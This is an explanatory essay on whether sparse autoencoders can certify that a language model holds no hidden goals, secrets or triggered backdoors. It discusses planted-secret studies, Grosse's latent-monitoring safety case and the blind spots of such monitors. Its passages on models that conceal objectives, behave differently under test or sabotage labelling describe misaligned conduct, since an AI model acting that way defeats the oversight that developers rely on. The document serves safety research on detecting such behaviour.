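# Can sparse features certify that a model has no hidden content?

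## Features, sparse autoencoders and hidden content

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few parts drawn from a very large set, and many of the parts correspond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, sarcasm or an error in a piece of code. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Safety researchers care about it because developers can test what a language model does but have no inventory of what it has learned. Developers design the training process, and that process sets the model's billions of numbers.

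An SAE seems to provide that inventory. If the inventory were complete and readable, an inspector could search it for a concealed goal, for example, and issue a certificate of absence if they found none. A certificate of absence is a justified claim, with a stated confidence, that the model lacks a given kind of hidden content. This is a far stronger claim than "many of the parts are readable". Understanding how much stronger requires knowing what an SAE takes as input, what it outputs and what it leaves out.

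### Activations, directions and features

A transformer, the usual design for a language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and the output of every layer so far, and it carries information between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation, and an SAE takes these activations apart.

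The individual numbers in the residual stream have no special meaning. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would give a model with identical behaviour and completely different coordinates. Any meaning must therefore lie in directions through the space, and the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) splits the hypothesis into two parts: when several concepts are present their vectors add up, and the strength of a concept is the length of its vector. The classic evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Researchers dispute the strong form of the hypothesis, in which every concept works this way.

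It is hard to define what counts as a concept. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions of a "feature". The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". The second, any property that humans understand, is too narrow because a model that predicts protein folding may rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has described. They tentatively settle on the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single computing unit).

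The objection to the second definition, that humans may have no word for a dangerous feature, matters most for a safety inspection. So "feature" here means a property that the model represents, whether or not any tool has found it.

### Superposition

Inspecting a model neuron by neuron is difficult because features don't each have their own neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

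A space of *n* dimensions has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so there is room for many more features than dimensions. However, when one feature is active, features whose directions overlap with it look slightly active too, which is called interference.

Whether a model benefits from storing several features in a shared dimension depends on how rare the features are. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two features that share a single number. Each is present with probability *p*, independently of the other. The first is stored as +1 and the second as −1, so a positive number means the first feature is present and a negative number means the second is. This code fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero, which is also the code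 for neither. The expected squared error over the two features is 2*p*², compared with *p* if the number stores one feature and ignores the other. For features present in one in a hundred inputs, these errors are 0.0002 and 0.01, so sharing makes the error fifty times smaller. Sharing gives a larger error when *p* is above ½.

Networks learn such codes in training without anyone designing them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, meaning active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The group warned that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks. In large language models, superposition is still an inference, though a well-supported one, based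 on neurons that respond to several unrelated things and on the success of tools that assume superposition. If it does hold, the width of the residual stream is a poor guide to the number of features, and nobody knows that number for any production model (one with the size and training of the models developers offer to the public).

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Undoing superposition takes a decomposition with more parts than dimensions. There are infinitely many ways to write a vector of two numbers as a sum of three directions, so the decomposition needs a further constraint. Bricken and colleagues explain that assuming only a few of the parts are present at once makes it possible. The primer in *Position* (2025) starts from the classic autoencoder, which compresses its input into fewer numbers. An SAE may instead use many more numbers than its input has, as long as nearly all of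 them are zero.

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, a public release of more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models, give the standard form. Let *x* be an activation with *n* numbers. The encoder turns it into *M* numbers, with *M* much larger than *n*, and the decoder turns those back into an estimate of *x*:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

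Each of the *M* units is a latent. Its entry in *f*(*x*) is how active it is on this input, and its column in the decoder matrix is its direction in the model's activation space. The function σ sets negative or weak entries to zero. The whole set of latents that one SAE has learned is its dictionary. Training adjusts the matrices *W* and the offsets *b* to make the following loss small, on average, over billions of tokens of text:

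$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x) \rVert_0$$

The first term is the squared size of the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second is λ times the number of active latents. Earlier SAEs, including those of Bricken and colleagues, penalized the total size of the latent activations instead of the number of active latents, and some later ones keep only the *K* largest activations and set the rest to zero. None of these versions has a loss term for meaning or for what the model later does with the activation. Latents often turn out to be readable anyway, which is a surprising empirical finding.

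During training, a latent can stop responding to anything. Researchers call it dead if it never activates on a large sample of text. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of up to 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and checked for dead latents using a sample of 10 million tokens. A dictionary's advertised size includes its dead latents, so it overstates the number of useful ones.

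### A small example

Suppose the activation space is a plane and the dictionary has three latents, whose directions have length one and point 120 degrees apart:

- *d*₁ = (1, 0)
- *d*₂ = (−0.5, 0.87)
- *d*₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement to show three features sharing two dimensions, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) has a similar picture with three colours. We assume the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and sets negative results to zero, with no offsets.

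For the activation *x* = (2, 0.5), the three products are 2, −0.57 and −1.43. Setting the negative products to zero gives the latents (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × *d*₁ = (2, 0). The reconstruction error is (0, 0.5), and its squared length is 0.25.

The dictionary can also reconstruct the same activation exactly, since 2.29 of *d*₁ plus 0.58 of *d*₂ gives (2, 0.5), up to rounding. But this requires two active latents. Under the loss above, the exact reconstruction has a loss of 2λ and the imperfect one has a loss of 0.25 + λ, so the imperfect one has the lower loss for any λ above 0.25. The error therefore comes from the sparsity term rather than from poor training.

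To judge a dictionary as a whole, researchers commonly report the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU): the average squared reconstruction error, divided by the average squared error of always guessing the mean activation. Suppose a test sample has six activations:

| Activation | Times in sample | Latents | Rebuilt as | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0.5) | 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.25 |
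| (2, −0.5) | 1 | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0.25 |
| (−1, 1.73) | 2 | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) | 0 |
| (−1, −1.73) | 2 | (0, 0, 2) | (−1, −1.73) | 0 |

The mean of the six is (0, 0). The squared errors sum to 0.5, and the squared distances from the mean sum to 24.5, so the FVU is 0.5/24.5, or about 2%. By this measure the dictionary looks excellent, but the first two rows have the same latents. The model's later layers receive two different vectors and could treat them in opposite ways, while anyone reading the latents can't tell them apart. Lieberum and colleagues warn for this reason that FVU doesn't account for the causal effect of an error on the model's output.

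Real dictionaries leave out much more than 2%. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses Gemma Scope SAEs on the smallest Gemma 2 model. On the study's task prompts, the FVU runs from 0.06 at the first layer to 0.53 near the last, where the SAE fails to capture more than half of the variance. These SAEs are not the best case, because they have about 16,000 latents each, the narrowest width in the release.

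### Why a latent is not a feature

Much of the early literature used "feature" both for what the model represents and for the units of the SAE. Lieberum and colleagues deliberately called the units latents instead, and the distinction is worth keeping strictly because a latent may or may not match a feature of the model. Researchers choose the number of latents before training starts. Gemma Scope has more than 30 million across all its SAEs, and its developers note that many probably overlap, so the total can't be used to count the features in Gemma 2. Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact.

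Gaps in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary hardly matter for most uses. Someone who wants to find out why a model gave a strange answer can look at the active latents, form a guess and test it, and an incomplete dictionary will still often supply the clue. But a certificate of absence makes a claim about the model's features, while an inspector searches the dictionary's latents. The inspector can check, at least in principle, that no latent concerns sabotage. Nearly all the difficulty is in showing that no feature concerns sabotage either. That conclusion follows only if every relevant feature has a matching latent and the inspector has understood that latent correctly.

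To interpret a latent, researchers start with the texts that activate it most strongly. No team can read these texts for millions of latents, so researchers automate the labelling by showing the texts to a language model and having it write a short description. Templeton and colleagues also had Claude 3 Opus grade, from 0 to 3, how well a proposed description fitted the text on which a latent fired. Researchers can also test a label by forcing the latent on or off while the model under study runs and checking whether the output changes as the label implies.

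A good fit with the activating text shows that the latent tracks a concept, but only the intervention tests whether the direction affects what the model does.

### Hidden content

Hidden content is knowledge, goals or conditional behaviours in a model that ordinary testing has not revealed. Researchers study it mostly by putting it into models themselves, so they can check their methods against a known answer.

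A model may use a fact that it will not state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained a version of Gemma 2 on 500 questions where the right reply depends on whether the user is a man or a woman. The replies always suited the same gender, and further examples trained the model to say it has no information about the user's gender, which it does when asked directly. On two-choice questions where the answer depends on gender, it picks the fitting answer far more often than the original model, which scores at about chance. The individual replies mostly look harmless, so this kind of secret is hard to spot by reading transcripts.

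A model may also pursue an objective that it does not reveal. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue such an objective and conceal it.

The third kind is a behaviour that appears only on a rare trigger. Cywiński and colleagues approximated this with Llama 3.3, a larger open model from Meta. The prompt contains an ordinary request and a second instruction written in Base64, a standard encoding of data as letters and digits that looks like gibberish. The model follows both, for example by replying in Polish or entirely in capitals, but will not reveal what the encoded string means. The approximation is imperfect because the original Llama could already decode some Base64, but it illustrates how an auditor who never sends such a string would see only an ordinary assistant, however many other prompts they try.

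Cywiński and colleagues state that a model must represent a secret internally to act on it. The case for looking inside the model rests on this premise, which seems roughly right. If it holds, the secret is somewhere in the activations on inputs where the model is using it, but a particular dictionary may not have a latent for it.

A dictionary may also contain alarming latents when the model has done nothing wrong. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found latents for deception, power-seeking and the production of bioweapons. They cautioned against reading much into this, because knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different. A model that had never deceived anyone would still need the concept of a lie to summarise *Othello*. Any capable model should therefore have a deception latent, and its absence would suggest that the dictionary is incomplete. A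 certificate has to rule out a particular use of the concept, including on inputs that nobody has tried.

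## The argument from a complete list of features

The argument for a certificate of absence goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, where Elhage, Hume and colleagues looked for a way to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate people. They conceded that it was unclear how to show this, but suggested using a complete list of the model's features. With such a list, a researcher could make claims about every feature and work towards saying that a certain kind of mechanism occurs nowhere in the network. The list might also help with "unknown unknowns", dangers no tester has thought of, because someone who reads all of it will eventually find them.

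### From every input to every feature

Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, an essay on the field's long-term aims, explained that claims like "a model will never lie" are hard to verify because they cover every possible input. Machine learning usually measures average performance on inputs from a known source, and a model that lies on one prompt in a billion would still score almost perfectly. Testing every prompt is infeasible, since a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of just ten tokens.

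A list of a model's features would be long, but far shorter than a list of its possible inputs. If the model processes every input with features from the list, including inputs nobody has tried, then checking each feature once covers all inputs. This is roughly what Olah meant when he wrote that a complete set of features might provide something to enumerate over. He said this would depend on solving superposition and scaling the analysis up to large models, and he called it a "vague, highly speculative idea".

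In a network without superposition, each feature could have its own neuron, and the list of neurons would be the list of features. Elhage and colleagues therefore called any method that can enumerate a model's features a "solution to superposition". One approach is to train models without superposition, which probably makes them perform worse for their size. Another is to train an ordinary model and recover its features afterwards, as SAEs do. A hybrid would reduce superposition during training to make the features easier to recover later. The group noted that when features are recovered afterwards, nobody knows how many there are to find, so nobody knows when to stop. This drawback matters a great deal for a certificate.

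They added in a footnote that a capable model will have deception features anyway, so the more useful claim would be that none of them takes part in certain circuits. A circuit is a group of features together with the weights that connect them. Checking circuits is a much bigger job, because the 34 million latents in Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary form about 580 trillion pairs, and a circuit can involve many more than two latents. Olah hoped that features would come in families, so that people could understand them through their structure, as they do with a huge database. He had examples of such families from vision models but only hints of them from language models.

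### The four premises

An inspector who uses an SAE's dictionary as the complete list relies on four premises:

1. The dictionary holds every relevant feature.
2. Nothing that matters lies in the reconstruction error.
3. The latents are the model's own units.
4. A latent's label and its silence mean what they seem to mean, in deployment as well as in testing.

Therefore, a clean inspection (one that finds no sign of a given kind of hidden content) shows that the model has none.

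The reasoning is valid. Suppose a model has a concealed goal of sabotaging its users' code. If the dictionary holds every relevant feature, the goal has a latent. If the latents are the model's own units, that latent represents the whole goal rather than a fragment of it. If the reconstruction error is harmless, the latents leave out nothing about the goal. And if labels and inactivity are both reliable evidence, the inspector will recognise the latent and won't mistake an inactive latent for a harmless one. The inspector would therefore find the goal if it existed, so finding nothing means that the model has no such goal.

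The argument also fails if any one premise is false. The dictionary may have no latent for the goal, so an inspector could read all of it and still miss the goal. Even if sabotage does have a latent, that latent may capture only the topic, while the difference between describing sabotage and carrying it out is in the reconstruction error. If the model represents a plan as a single unit and the SAE splits it into fifty latents that each look harmless, an inspector who checks latents one at a time will clear all fifty. A latent labeled "software testing" may also respond to gaps in oversight. And a latent that was inactive on ten million test prompts may fire on the first prompt in deployment that contains a trigger.

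The first premise depends on the assumption that whatever a model knows or pursues takes the form of a feature. Smith (2024), who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but was writing in his own name, doubts this in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He borrows the idea of tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program may follow the rule for how knights move without any part that represents the rule, because its circuits and heuristics together produce that behavior. If dangerous dispositions can also be tacit, a complete list of features could omit them. The premise of Cywiński and colleagues, that a model must represent a secret to act on it, would then hold only in a loose sense of "represent".

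The argument also needs all four premises to be true. Someone who is 90% sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only 66% sure of all four. If any premise is false, the model may still be safe, but a clean inspection no longer rules out the danger.

### From "many" to "all"

Most of the published success of SAEs consists of finding very large numbers of readable features. This is progress towards completeness in a sense, but the number of features found doesn't show whether any are missing, or how many. A dictionary that matches a million features covers 99% of a model's features if the model has 1.01 million and 10% if it has ten million, and an inspector would see the same million in both cases.

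The missing features are also unlikely to be a random sample. An SAE is trained to minimise average error, so the benefit of learning a latent is proportional to how often it helps. If two features are equally strong, but one is present on one token in a thousand and the other on one in a billion, leaving out the first adds a million times as much reconstruction error as leaving out the second. Training therefore does little to make the SAE learn hidden content with a rare trigger.

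The features an SAE finds also depend on its training text. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text usually lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts have one. Refusal is a familiar chatbot behaviour, yet someone browsing the readable latents of an SAE trained on general text would have had no obvious reason to suspect that a good latent for it was missing.

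Finally, an SAE can only return sums of directions. Its successes confirm that some concepts are directions, which few researchers dispute, but they are weak evidence that every concept is. Smith makes this point about the strategy of enumerating all the features and checking whether each is safe, which he traces to both *Toy Models of Superposition* and Olah's essay. Smith, who works on SAEs himself, thinks they are worth pursuing even if some concepts aren't directions, but he isn't sure that enumeration is a good strategy in that case. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for safety, that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

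It helps to separate four claims that are easy to run together:

- **Some features are readable.** One good example is enough. Templeton and colleagues asked Claude 3 Sonnet to forget something, which its architecture can't do, and it claimed to have complied. Among the latents active just before its answer, they found one that represents internal conflicts or dilemmas. This is a useful clue however incomplete the dictionary is.
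- **Most features are readable.** Researchers can grade a random sample of latents, but that only tells them about latents. A dictionary could be 90% readable and still match a tenth of the model's features.
- **No feature of a given kind is active on the tested inputs.** This is a negative claim, though a limited one. It requires latents for that kind of feature, labels that identify them and some evidence that they fire when they should.
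- **No feature of that kind exists.** Now the claim also covers every input that nobody has tested, and every feature that the dictionary lacks.

Only the last claim is a certificate of absence. Here "of that kind" has to mean something like "a deception feature that steers what the model does". Better labels and more readable latents are direct evidence for the first two claims. To support the others, an inspector needs to know how often the method misses something that is there.

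### A safety case built on latents

In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), a post on Anthropic's alignment blog, Roger Grosse worked out how a developer might use latents to argue that a dangerous model is safe to deploy. ASL-4 was a level of risk that Anthropic had not yet defined when Grosse wrote the post. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this definition from a Ministry of Defence standard. The format formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

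Grosse writes as an imagined developer who can't rule out that their model is capable of causing a catastrophe or committing sabotage. Sabotage here includes harming the organisation that uses the model, behaving differently when tested and undermining oversight. The last two make the problem hard, because a model capable of them could also spoil the evaluations meant to detect them. All the evidence in the sketch is hypothetical, and Grosse assumes that the experiments go well. Even so, he judges that none of his three sketches fully succeeds.

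The imagined developer trains dictionaries on every layer of the model and lists many human concepts related to sabotage, such as secret agendas and malign plans. A weaker model that has raised no concern in sabotage tests labels the latents, and the developer picks out those that match the list. The developer also looks for latents that activate when they instruct the model to misbehave or steer its activations toward misbehavior. People then sort the candidates by level of concern. A moderate-concern latent, such as one for deception, is a worry only if it fires often in some context. A high-concern latent, such as one for the intent to carry out a harmful plan, should fire so rarely in innocent use that one activation justifies ending the session.

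It isn't obvious that latents of high concern exist. Grosse points out that a latent for "intent to carry out a harmful plan" will probably fire when the model writes about Voldemort. In *Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill's Shortform*, Goldowsky-Dill asked how anyone would find latents of high concern, since a dictionary generally learns only what occurs in its data and these should hardly ever occur. Someone, apparently Grosse, replied that this was an open problem and suggested a rule over combinations of latents, such as raising the alarm when the latent for harmful intent is active and the latents that attribute the thoughts to a fictional character are not. Labelling could also be a problem. If only a very capable model can interpret the subtlest latents, that model could sabotage the labelling, so the developer needs some other reason to trust it.

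Once the model is in use, the developer monitors the flagged latents continuously. If those of high concern fire more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. In one respect, this requires less of the inspection than a certificate issued before release, because the developer can still notice a latent that was silent in testing if it fires later. But this only works if the dictionary contains the latent and the developer has flagged it. Grosse also worries that a model's representations may change over a long conversation, until the latents no longer detect the reasoning they once did.

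To catch a model that behaves well only under test, the developer runs the same evaluations with two introductions, one describing a test and the other describing unmonitored use. The developer strengthens latents related to truth so that the model treats each introduction as true, then compares its behaviour. Similar behaviour under both would be evidence that the model isn't adapting to the test. However, forcing latents on can produce very unusual activations, which alone may make the model behave oddly.

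Grosse's treatment of missing features is the most interesting part for a certificate of absence because it tries to quantify how rare a feature can be before a dictionary misses it. The developer first measures how many training examples it takes to insert a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only in a specific context), then how many occurrences a dictionary needs to learn a feature. Suppose a backdoor takes 1,000 examples and a dictionary needs 100 occurrences. A random tenth of the model's training data would contain about 100 of the backdoor examples, which is borderline for an SAE trained on that sample. A random fifth would contain about 200, so the SAE should learn the feature. Grosse assumes that a deliberately designed backdoor needs fewer examples than anything that arises by accident, so a dictionary good enough for backdoors would also be good enough for accidental problems.

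This is a clever way to turn an open-ended worry into a measurable one, but it depends on how many examples a model needs to learn a backdoor and how many the dictionary needs to learn a feature for it. If the model needs only ten and the dictionary needs 100, even training the dictionary on all the data won't help. Grosse accepts that the experiment might fail to rule out missing features, or might require an impractical number of samples or latents. He regards backdoors from deliberately poisoned data as especially hard.

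The developer then tests the whole method on planted cases, with hypothetical results. In three models deliberately trained to be malign, the flagged latents fire every time the model misbehaves and stay inactive in benign situations, and switching them off prevents the harm. In a separate contest, a red team trains models with secret bad behaviour, and a blue team using the full procedure catches them every time. The red team knows the procedure but not the particular latents, and it has to explain how its model's behaviour could plausibly arise in training.

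Real results would probably be harder to interpret. It's unclear whether a method has passed if the red team wins once and the blue team then improves the method and wins every later round. Over repeated rounds, the blue team might also tune its method to the sorts of models that red teams happen to build.

Unlike the enumeration proposal, Grosse's argument requires only that seriously harmful reasoning always sets off a flagged latent. The developer can test this claim directly, without first settling each of the four premises. Grosse doesn't claim that the latents are the model's own units, or even that the model reasons in discrete features, although he expects the method to work well only if features describe the model's reasoning reasonably well. The drawback is that the argument then depends mostly on the planted cases, so it matters how many there are and how closely they resemble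 the real danger.

### How much a clean inspection is worth

The key number is the miss rate *m*, the probability that an inspection finds nothing although the hidden content is there. Let *p* be the probability, before the inspection, that the model has hidden content of the kind in question. If the inspection never raises a false alarm, Bayes' rule gives the probability that remains after a clean result:

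$$P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{clean}) = \frac{p\,m}{p\,m + (1 - p)}$$

Suppose *p* is 5% and *m* is 25%. Out of 10,000 such models, 500 have hidden content, and the inspection misses 125 of them. The other 9,500 have none, and all of them pass. So 125 of the 9,625 models that pass have hidden content, or about 1.3%. If the miss rate were 1%, the inspection would miss only 5 of the 500, and the probability that a passing model has hidden content would be 5 in 9,505, or about 0.05%.

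A clean result is therefore always some evidence, as long as the inspection catches something and has no false alarms. Whether it is enough depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who starts at 50% ends at 20% with the 25% miss rate and at about 1% with the 1% miss rate. False alarms weaken a clean result because fewer harmless models pass. If the inspection flags half of the harmless models, the 1.3% becomes 2.6%.

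Nobody knows the miss rate in advance, so a developer has to estimate it from planted cases. If the true miss rate is *m*, the probability of finding the hidden content in all of *n* independent cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 1%, the developer needs enough cases that a perfect score would be unlikely at any higher rate:

$$0.99^{\,n} \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

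This requires finding all of 299 planted cases, or all but one of 473. The table shows the bound on the miss rate that a perfect score on fewer cases can support, and what would remain after a clean inspection if the miss rate equaled that bound.

| Planted cases, all found | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) | Left of a 5% prior | Left of a 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 3.2% | 39% |
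| 11 | 24% | 1.2% | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 0.05% | 1.0% |

The first row matches the three malign models in Grosse's sketch. An inspection that misses more than half of what it looks for could still catch all three. His red-team contests would add cases. He doesn't say how many, but he notes that such models are difficult to create. Reaching 299 cases would take a lot of work. If the latents change during the later stages of a model's training, the developer may have to repeat the entire procedure for each planted case, including training new dictionaries for every layer.

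The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and representative. Three hundred models made from the same recipe, with only the trigger word changed, are closer to one case than to 300. Making the cases representative is even harder, because they have to resemble the hidden content that might actually arise, and nobody has a collection of real examples to sample from. Grosse acknowledges as a limitation that real misalignment may work through mechanisms quite unlike the planted ones.

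Even modest doubt about whether planted cases resemble real hidden content affects the result more than the measured miss rate does. Suppose a developer has established a 1% miss rate on planted cases but thinks there is a 5% chance that real hidden content is different enough for the inspection to miss it every time. The effective miss rate is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%, and a clean inspection lowers the probability of hidden content from 5% to 0.3%, instead of to 0.05%. Adding more planted cases of the same sort barely helps, because the probability would still be about 0.26% even if the inspection found every one of an unlimited number.

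## Whether the dictionary holds every feature of a production model

The first premise is that the dictionary holds every relevant feature. Nobody can check this by counting, because nobody knows how many features a production model has. Researchers can instead pick facts that the model can clearly reproduce and check whether each has a latent. When Templeton and colleagues did this for Claude 3 Sonnet, even their largest dictionary lacked latents for many ordinary facts. It is harder to work out how fast this gap shrinks as dictionaries grow, and what closing it would require.

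### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues studied one place in the model, the residual stream halfway through the layers. They chose the residual stream partly because it takes less compute to work with, and the middle layer because they expected to find abstract features there. They also hoped to reduce a problem they call cross-layer superposition, where a model spreads one feature over several layers. The residual stream is a running total of the layers' outputs, so at the middle layer it holds what earlier layers contributed but not what later layers add. A feature that is only partly computed by that point will still look wrong.

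The three SAEs averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance (an FVU of at most 35%).

| Latents | Dead | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest, but only about 11 times as many live ones.

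Some of the additional live latents represent new concepts. For example, the two larger dictionaries have a group of latents about earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest. Other latents split a concept that a smaller dictionary already had. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. Splitting is often useful, but the number of live latents can then grow faster than the range of concepts they cover.

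### The London boroughs

To measure how well a dictionary covers a subject, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five most active latents on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then described each latent from the texts that activate it, and a person judged whether any description was specific to the concept or some part of it. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists wouldn't count as a Feynman latent, but one for mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman, would barely count.

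Claude 3 Sonnet can list all 32 London boroughs and name tens of streets in many of them. But the test found latents in the largest dictionary for only about 60% of the boroughs, and none for the other 13 or so.

The 60% is a rough figure. The test would have missed a borough's latent if it was the sixth most active or had a poor description, but the test could also have counted a latent for only part of a borough as a success. The figure also doesn't measure the dictionary's coverage of the whole model. Boroughs are fairly well known, and the dictionary presumably covers a smaller share of the streets inside them.

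The test also needs a list of what should be there, which is a more serious limitation for a certificate of absence. The boroughs of London are easy to look up, but nobody has a list of the goals or triggers that might be hidden in a model, so nobody can measure a dictionary's coverage of them this way. The test can show that a dictionary is incomplete, as it did here, but even a perfect score on every list researchers tried would not prove the first premise.

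In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published two months after the Sonnet study, Olah used similar local knowledge to estimate how many features the dictionary was missing. The dictionary had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude can also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and where its streets cross. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model probably has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary captured, or more than a billion in one layer. This estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature, which nobody has shown. Anthropic also asks readers to treat these informal notes like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting.

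Olah compared the missing features to dark matter. They may be the vast majority of all features, each so rare that current methods can't detect it. He added that they matter less because they are uncommon. That is true if the aim is to explain most of what a model does, but a certificate also has to cover what a model does once in a billion tokens.

### How rare a concept can be

The boroughs show that some features are missing. To find out which, Templeton and colleagues took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They favoured names with only one common meaning and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequently mentioned elements almost always had a latent, and rarely mentioned ones did not.

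In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, which had about 12 million live latents, this cutoff is roughly one mention in 12 million tokens. The cutoff was similar across the four categories.

Templeton and colleagues speculate that this may be connected to Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common word or concept is about 1/*n* as common as the first. If an SAE learns the most common features first and spends one latent on each, then *N* live latents cover the *N* most common features. Ten times as many latents would therefore reach features ten times rarer.

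By this rule, finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion live latents, about 83 times the 12 million in the largest dictionary. The compute needed to train an SAE grows with the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. If the SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the amount of training text must also grow 83-fold. The compute then grows by 83 × 83, or about 7,000 times.

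This is only an illustration. It extends a pattern found in single-word names, over a twelvefold range of dictionary sizes, to a dictionary 83 times larger. It also assumes that the share of dead latents stays at 65%, although that share rose with each larger dictionary. That much compute would give only an even chance of finding any given concept of that rarity, in one layer, so an inspector who wanted to be nearly certain would need a still larger dictionary.

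Suppose, using an invented figure, that training the largest dictionary took one ten-thousandth of the compute used to train the model. A dictionary that needed 7,000 times as much compute would take 70% of the model's training compute. Training one this size for each of 60 layers would take 42 times as much compute as training the model did.

Templeton and colleagues don't give a number, but they also think it quite likely that they are orders of magnitude short of a full set of features, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model. They call this untenable and say that the field needs much more efficient algorithms. They suggest dividing the SAE into specialised parts and running only a few on each token, or using information about how activations affect the output to learn rare features from fewer examples.

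Capturing rare features may take less compute if what matters is how often a concept appears in the SAE's training text, which researchers can change. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell whether this frequency or the frequency in the model's own training data mattered, because the two were very similar. Sharkey and colleagues usually found no refusal latent in SAEs trained without chat transcripts, which suggests that the SAE's text matters a lot. A developer worried about sabotage could therefore train the SAE on text with far more sabotage in it. This seems sensible, and would take much less than 7,000 times the compute. But it only helps with dangers the developer has thought of, and for hidden content with an unknown trigger, nobody knows which text to add.

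### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations, again at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. They largely solved the problem of dead latents with two changes to training. Each latent starts out responding to the same direction that it writes to the reconstruction, and an extra loss term trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the live ones missed, so that they can become useful again. Only 7% of the finished SAE's latents were dead, compared with up to 90% in some of the group's tests without such measures. That left about 15 million live latents, more than Anthropic got from a dictionary twice the size.

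The SAE was trained on 40 billion tokens, so a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have come up about 40 times, fewer than the 100 occurrences Grosse's hypothetical dictionary needed to learn a feature. The training text was also split into pieces of just 64 tokens, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviours. Anything the model represents only after a long conversation would never have appeared in the SAE's training data.

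They fitted a formula for how the reconstruction error falls as the SAE gets more compute:

$$\text{FVU} \approx 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084}$$

Here *C* is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, on general text.) The second term shrinks very slowly as *C* grows. The formula gives an FVU of about 0.24 if training the SAE takes a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute, about 0.15 if it takes as much compute as pretraining GPT-4, and 0.13 if it takes a hundred times that.

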